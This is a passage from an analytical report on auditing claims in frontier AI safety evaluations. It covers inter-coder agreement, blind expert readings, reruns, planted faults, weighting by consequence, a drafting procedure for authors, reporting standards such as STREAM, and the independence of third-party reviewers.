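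Boutron and colleagues already knew the main result of every trial, so they could judge the wording without reanalysing the data. AI auditors could similarly select results that fell between a developer's thresholds for ruling a danger out and ruling it in, then check how each document described them. This method counts only interpretation failures, since a trial with badly collected data but modest wording would pass. It therefore cannot measure the relative frequency of measurement and interpretation failures by itself.

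#### Two coders who work separately

Two people would then classify each claim using the four-outcome procedure described earlier. They should agree on written rules before they see any claims, and neither should see the other's classifications. Someone else should remove the developer's name and any information about events after publication, although people who know the field will still recognise some models.

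The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose each coder labels 60 claims and finds 36 supported, 16 unsupported because of interpretation and 8 unsupported because of data. They give 48 claims the same label, so observed agreement (p_o) is 80%. With these totals, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about 45%. Kappa is therefore 0.64, which looks respectable, though much of it comes from agreement on which claims are supported.

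The audit is meant to measure the kind of failure, and coders could agree much less on that than on whether a claim is supported. Suppose both coders call the same 21 of the 60 claims unsupported and agree on the kind of failure for 15 of them. If each labels 14 of the 21 as interpretation failures, they would agree on 56% by chance, so kappa is only 0.36. Publishing only the first kappa would make the audit's main result look more reliable than it is.

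Alfaqeeh and colleagues got a kappa of 0.89 on 48 claims that two people had labelled. Their coders had an easier task, because identifying which run produced a number is more clear-cut than judging whether a safety argument is strong enough. The researchers also tested an AI model as a checker, and it recognised more of the well-supported claims than their rule-based program did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. AI models could help search long documents, but people would need to check their labels.

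#### Readers who have not seen the conclusion

Coders who know what a developer concluded may find it hard to imagine another interpretation. Auditors can avoid this by giving several specialists the question, tasks, logs and scores, but not the conclusion. Each specialist then writes the strongest claim they would defend.

Large experiments in other fields suggest that the answers will vary. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked them to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and on average a fifth of the teams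 disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

One independent reader is therefore not enough. If five specialists all write a weaker claim than the developer's, the developer probably made an interpretation failure. If all five answer that the data cannot settle the question, there was a measurement failure, and publishing a confident claim would add an interpretation failure. If they disagree with one another, the auditors should record the claim as disputed, because a developer whose conclusion lies within the range of competent readings has not clearly misread the data.

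The specialists should also write down their intermediate steps. Some of the neuroscience teams that reached different verdicts had produced very similar maps of brain activity partway through, so their analyses must have diverged after that point. If specialists in an AI audit agreed on a model's success rate but disagreed on what it implies for real attacks, the warrant would need more scrutiny than the scoring.

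#### Reruns of a random subset

Some data faults leave no trace in any record, so neither coders nor specialists can find them. The auditors therefore need to rerun the tests behind a random sample of all the claims, including those that looked sound. If they rerun only suspicious tests, they won't learn how many of the others were broken.

A rerun should use independently built tools, because the original tools would repeat any fault they had. It should use the same version of the model, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. Scores also vary by chance, so a slightly different result is not evidence of a fault. These requirements make reruns the most expensive part of the audit, and for a trial with human volunteers, a rerun could cost as much as the original study.

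### A worked example

Suppose the auditors settle their disagreements and get these results for 60 claims:

| Final verdict | Claims | Share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 36 | – |
| Unsupported through interpretation | 16 | 67% |
| Unsupported through data | 8 | 33% |

Of the 60 claims, 24 (40%) are unsupported, and 16 of those 24 (67%) are interpretation failures. Interpretation failures therefore appear to be more common, but the audit does not establish this, because the 95% Wilson interval for their share is about 47% to 82%, which includes an even split. If the true share is 67%, the auditors would need about 68 unsupported claims for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split. At the same 40% rate, they would have to audit about 170 claims.

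The interval is also too narrow if claims from one document tend to fail in the same way. Suppose the 24 unsupported claims come from 12 reports, two from each, and both claims in a report always have the same kind of fault. The auditors then have only 12 independent results. The share is still 67%, but the interval widens to 39–86%.

The percentages depend on how claims with both faults are classified. In this example, the auditors put a claim under data whenever the question could not be answered from the evidence, even if the developer had also overstated the result. Suppose the developer had also overstated the result in 5 of those 8 claims. Then 21 of the 24 claims (88%) involve some interpretation failure and 8 (33%) involve some measurement failure. The 67% and the 88% are both correct, so anyone publishing a figure would have to specify which rule produced it.

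### Faults that auditors miss

The 67% figure is correct only if the auditors find both kinds of failure equally well, which is unlikely. If they catch every interpretation failure but only half of the data failures, the true number of data failures is 16, and the interpretation share is 16 out of 32, or 50%. If they instead catch every data failure but only half of the interpretation failures, the share is 32 out of 40, or 80%.

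METR's experience suggests that some data faults are found only because an outsider with access asks questions. In 2025, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on what its models wrote in their reasoning. According to METR, when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. In 2026, after Anthropic privately disclosed problems with one sabotage experiment, METR judged it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

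Reruns can correct for missed data faults. Suppose the auditors rerun the tests behind 18 of the 36 claims they had called supported, and find that 4 have hidden faults serious enough to undermine the claim. The best estimate is then that 8 of the 36 have such faults, which lowers the interpretation share to 50%. A 95% interval for the number of hidden faults runs from 4 to 14, which corresponds to a share from 57% down to 42%. That range does not include the uncertainty from sampling only 60 claims.

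Auditors can save money by checking doubtful claims more often than others, as long as they correct for this when estimating the error rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a check in which experts, without knowing an automated system's verdicts, reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found 5 errors. The error rate was 27.3% among claims that a second AI judge had disputed and 2.2% among randomly chosen ones. Correcting for the oversampling of disputed claims lowered the overall error rate from 5% to 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

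Another way to estimate what auditors miss is to plant faults, for example by cutting off tool replies in a copy of the test logs or changing a few answer keys, and count how many the auditors find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way, with 100 errors planted in ten papers. It also cites a similar study at the University of Chicago, in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the planted errors. If the auditors in the worked example found data faults at that rate, the 8 they caught would imply about 11 in total, and the interpretation share would be 59%.

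Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, which *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* calls its most important limitation. Reruns don't have this problem, but they find only the faults that change a score noticeably. Using both methods on the same sample would give the auditors a rough check on each method.

### Hidden records and disputed codes

Auditors will not be able to classify some claims because they cannot see the evidence, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of research speed. Ordinary papers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about compressed models and found too little reported information to reach a verdict on 5 of them.

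These claims need their own category. Counting them as sound would reward secrecy, but counting them as failures would punish developers who had good reasons to withhold information. Suppose the auditors could not actually judge 12 of the 36 claims in the "supported" row. The interpretation share would be 44% if all 12 were data failures and 78% if all 12 were interpretation failures. Publishing that range would be more honest than leaving the 12 claims out.

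Access does not always solve the problem, since the developer may never have recorded what an auditor needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored four sets of agent records on how much of the evidence behind a decision they contained. The sets looked alike, but their scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 out of 1. None contained enough information to replay the decision under different conditions. Four sets are too few to show how common this problem is.

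Disagreements between coders can change the result as much as hidden records do. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed AI agents' work on real scientific requests. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, at least two found it in 26.9%, and all three found it in 12.9%. The rate can therefore vary by a factor of four depending on how many judges must agree. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the judge in the integrity check on a sample of 30 papers, the new judge passed twice as many as the original.

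In the invented audit, the two coders agreed that 21 claims were unsupported but disagreed about the kind of failure in six of them. If all six were data failures, interpretation failures would make up 52% of the 21 claims. If all six were interpretation failures, the share would be 81%. A third person could settle each dispute to produce a single number, but the auditors should also publish the original codes, since that person may only be choosing between two defensible readings. Where coders disagree because they understood the developer's question differently, rewriting the question and coding the claim again may resolve the disagreement.

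### Weighting by consequence

A simple count gives a careless adjective in an announcement the same weight as a faulty test on which a release depended. Auditors could give more weight to failures that affected a decision about releasing a model or adding safeguards. Suppose 1 of the 16 interpretation failures and 4 of the 8 data failures affected such a decision, and each of these gets a weight of 10 while every other failure gets a weight of 1. The weighted totals are then 25 for interpretation failures and 44 for data failures, and the share of interpretation failures falls from 67% to 36%.

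With a weight of 3 instead of 10, the share would be 53%. Statistical methods cannot determine the right weight, because it depends on how much worse one error is than another. Auditors can choose the weights before they code any claims and publish the unweighted count next to the weighted one.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* argues that failures of reproducibility are concentrated where claims matter most. If so, weighting claims by importance would give the most influence to the codes with the weakest evidence. Auditors could sample more of the important claims and use most of their reruns on them, then adjust for this when they estimate the overall rate.

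An audit should also record whether each failure understates or overstates danger, because ten errors in one direction do not cancel out ten in the other. The split between measurement and interpretation failures could differ by direction. For example, weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, so measurement failures might be more common among claims that understate danger, while headlines might account for more of the claims that overstate it. A single combined share would hide this difference.

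## Writing claims that the evidence supports

Authors can prevent many of these failures in their own reports without knowing which kind is more common. Interpretation failures are usually easier to prevent, because the data already exist and only the wording has to change. Wording claims carefully also helps authors find measurement failures, because when they cannot complete part of a claim, they often lack the data for it.

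### A procedure for authors

1. State the narrowest claim that still helps with the decision.
2. Name the model version and the test conditions, including the tools, the number of attempts and whether the model could refuse.
3. Give the result with its margin of error, and explain what the margin covers.
4. State the warrant.
5. Say what result would have changed the verdict.
6. List what nobody tested, starting with the gap most likely to change the verdict.

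A claim can also be too narrow. "The model copied the right file in 12 of 40 trials" is hard to dispute, but executives deciding on safeguards need to know what that result means for real firms.

Suppose the developer in the network example drafts the sentence "The model does not pose a cybersecurity risk." The author revises it in six steps:

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Does not pose a cybersecurity risk" becomes "is probably unable to break into a small firm's network without human help" | The team tested one ability, but risk also depends on who uses the model and how well firms defend themselves |
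| 2 | Add the version, the tools and the single attempt | A low score would mean little if the model had simply refused |
| 3 | Add 12 out of 40 and the interval | Readers can compare the result with the threshold |
| 4 | Add the experts' judgement about real firms | Other experts can dispute it |
| 5 | Add the line of 20 networks | Readers can see how close the verdict was |
| 6 | Add the main gaps in testing | Readers know where the verdict is most likely to fail |

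The finished claim is longer, but a reader can check it:

> The model is probably unable to break into a small firm's network without human help. We tested the 3 March version, which is the released model without its refusals. It broke into 12 of 40 practice networks (30%; 95% interval for similar networks, 18% to 45%), with a command line and one attempt at each. Before the test, our security experts judged that a model able to break into a real small firm's network would get into at least half of the practice networks. We would have added safeguards if it had got into 20 or more. We did not test repeated attempts, which could raise the score considerably, or networks defended by staff.

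A security expert could now argue that the practice networks are harder than real ones, and a statistician could ask how the team chose the 40. If a summary has room for only one line, the author can keep the conclusion, the score and the threshold of 20, and link to the rest.

The same steps work for warnings. A critic with the same data might write that the model "can hack companies". The evidence supports saying that the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks without help, and that nobody has tested it on a real company.

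### Setting the line before the test

Staff who set a threshold after seeing the score can choose one that gives the verdict they want. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer therefore reports which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before or after the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence of that skill and leads to more testing.

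The line of 20 in the network example has a weakness that the team could have found before the test. A model that would get into exactly half of all such networks would still score below 20 in about 44% of random draws of 40. If the team ruled out the capability only at 13 or fewer, such a model would pass in about 2% of draws. A better plan would have three outcomes:

- 13 or fewer: the model is probably below the threshold
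- 14 to 19: the team tests further
- 20 or more: the company adds safeguards

The actual score of 12 passes the stricter line too, but the team should not pretend that it had planned to use that line.

Developers may object that fixed thresholds are too crude for a decision that combines many kinds of evidence. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement. They suggest that the developer publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. The developer could revise this list as it learned more, and readers could see what had changed.

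### A check by someone outside the test team

People who ran a test know what they meant to write, so they easily miss a sentence that claims more. A colleague from outside the team should get the summary, the test plan and the raw results, and then:

- recalculate each number from the raw results
- find the evidence for each part of the claim, including any stated cause
- ask the authors what result would have led them to a different conclusion
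- repeat the check on every chart, announcement and shorter summary

The colleague can ask what the experimenters actually measured and what claims that supports, two questions Batalis learned in a graduate-school journal club. Asking them would probably have caught the wrong label on OpenAI's GPT-5 chart. It could also have led someone to question the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

The colleague needs permission to delay publication, because developers often write these reports under a release deadline. Under STREAM, developers also state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements about those results.

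### Four schemes for better reports

Several groups have published checklists or standards for reporting evaluations. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published benchmark results and shows what information is missing. Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations are for people who design, run and report tests of harmful tendencies.

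| Scheme | What it requires | Failures it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 criteria, from a sample question to the conditions for abandoning a conclusion | Measurement: unsuitable formats, weak elicitation. Interpretation: verdicts with no stated line | A bad test that the developer describes fully |
| Audit cards | Justifications, assumptions and limitations, plus six kinds of context such as access and payment | Measurement: too little access or time. Interpretation: unstated assumptions, conflicts of interest | Technical faults, which need a separate checklist |
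| Evaluation Cards | No new forms; the software uses existing public records | Measurement: scores that differ between testers. Interpretation: scores quoted without their conditions | Whether a verdict about risk follows from a score |
| Anthropic's recommendations | Voluntary good practice in design, running and reporting | Measurement: mostly faults that testers can fix before publication. Interpretation: faults in reporting | Errors in a report whose authors ignored the advice |

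Anthropic's recommendations explain that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. A report could use that longer wording and name the tests. In its list of what makes a good evaluation, Anthropic also advises testers to compare automatic graders with human experts, report how often they agree, and explain how simulated users may differ from real ones.

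Evaluation Cards similarly translate "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" into a statement that the model's accuracy was 0.994 on the advanced part of one version of that test.

### What the schemes found

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each chemical or biological benchmark, they marked each relevant criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two analysts usually made the first assessment separately, but only one did so for the Gemini report. All three researchers settled disagreements between analysts. They also invited the companies to object.

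The reports left out a great deal. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic satisfied no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. But the companies often omitted different things, and together they at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria. They could therefore improve their reports by including details that the other companies already report.

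None of the three companies satisfied the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which a company would abandon its conclusion. For example, without a sample from Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, readers cannot tell whether the test required planning or only recall of facts.

Reed and colleagues also showed how missing details can change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later tested both models on a harder format that asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been near saturation and hidden the improvement, which would be a measurement failure if the question was whether o3 had improved. SecureBio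 published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that an easier format might hide a gain.

Adding human experts' scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

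These results cover three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 and may not apply to current ones. The researchers had the overall impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

The other two studies covered more documents in less depth. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 for thoroughness on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest for evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned their assumptions, but none got full marks for them. Assumptions include the link between a test and the real world, so readers often have to guess the warrant.

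Ghosh and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none. The field for a preregistered plan was empty for every test.

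They also found 181 sets of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. The software uses the same cut-off for every test and ignores sampling error, so some of those differences could be due to chance, and treating every flagged difference as a mistake would be an interpretation failure.

### Complete reports and accurate claims

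All three scores measure how much a report discloses. A developer could satisfy STREAM with highly flawed tests and a bad risk assessment, as long as it published enough for outsiders to find the flaws. A report can get full marks for review on an audit card by explaining why nobody reviewed the work. Higher scores next year would be evidence of fuller reports, but would not establish that their claims had become more accurate.

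Experience in medicine suggests that a reporting standard will not prevent all misleading conclusions. Medical researchers have had a standard for reporting trials, called CONSORT, since the 1990s, but the 2010 study described earlier still found misleading conclusions in many trial abstracts. CONSORT may still have helped, since the study did not compare trials that followed it with trials that did not.

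To test the checklist, a developer could have writers use it on a randomly chosen half of their draft claims. Outside specialists would then judge all the claims without knowing which ones had been through the checklist. If they found as many unsupported claims in both halves, the checklist would have added paperwork without making the claims better supported.

Critics worry that checklists reward form over rigour. An author can fill in every box and still draw a bad conclusion, and a company that falsifies its data can satisfy any list. To discourage empty answers, STREAM replaces vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Ghosh and colleagues give no grades, so there is no pass mark to aim for. Both choices help, but somebody still has to read the answers. A checklist is most useful for finding the missing part of an argument, which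 readers can easily overlook in a fluent report.

Developers also have to withhold some details, for the security and commercial reasons discussed earlier. STREAM allows a developer to remove the dangerous parts of a sample question and describe its length and difficulty. The developer can show other sensitive details to an independent organisation, which then confirms in the report what it saw. Readers then have to trust the organisation. This arrangement doesn't justify omitting harmless information, such as the number of questions.

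Authors who fear overclaiming may write claims that are too vague to use. "The model may have some offensive capability under certain conditions" is almost impossible to disprove and gives an executive nothing to act on. Careful authors should still state a verdict, even if it is that the test could not answer the question. If the test was inconclusive, they should also say what they will do until they have better data. For example, the developer of a model that scored 17 out of 40 could write, "The result is inconclusive, so we are keeping the extra safeguards until a larger test is complete."

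### What outside reviewers can repair

Outside readers can find some faults without special access, as cheema did with Anthropic's figures on evaluation awareness. Confidential access lets reviewers check much more. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such assessments as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Reviewers should also be free to show that a claim is wrong, since an assessment that could only confirm it would add little evidence.

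The problems reviewers can find depend on their access. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report, which is enough to find a weak argument but not a broken tool. Reviewers who can run the finished model can repeat its tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this would still miss problems that arise when a company uses a model internally before release. It cites the security incident involving Hugging Face as an example. A reviewer with employee-level access can also read logs, examine earlier versions of the model and question staff.

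Such a reviewer can repair many interpretation failures by getting the developer to correct a sentence before publication. Measurement failures are harder to repair because finding one does not supply the missing data. For example, METR could criticise the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey, but it could not recover the more precise answers that staff might have given.

Review also requires the public to trust the reviewer instead of the company, because the public usually cannot see what the reviewer saw. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out terms for credible reviews. The letter says that reviewers should have full editorial control, and that no company should own them or make their payment depend on their findings. It also says that companies should use several evaluation organisations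 and let them report where they disagree, and that reviewers should disclose their methods, access and terms of work.

A review that falls short of these terms can still be useful if readers know how it falls short. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who disclosed this and reported that they had changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. In October 2026, Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

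Even a correct and well-publicised finding may not change what a company does. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the result does not show that they ignored 86% of warnings. Companies could make it easier to measure how often they ignore findings by publishing, beside each outside finding, what they changed or why they changed nothing.
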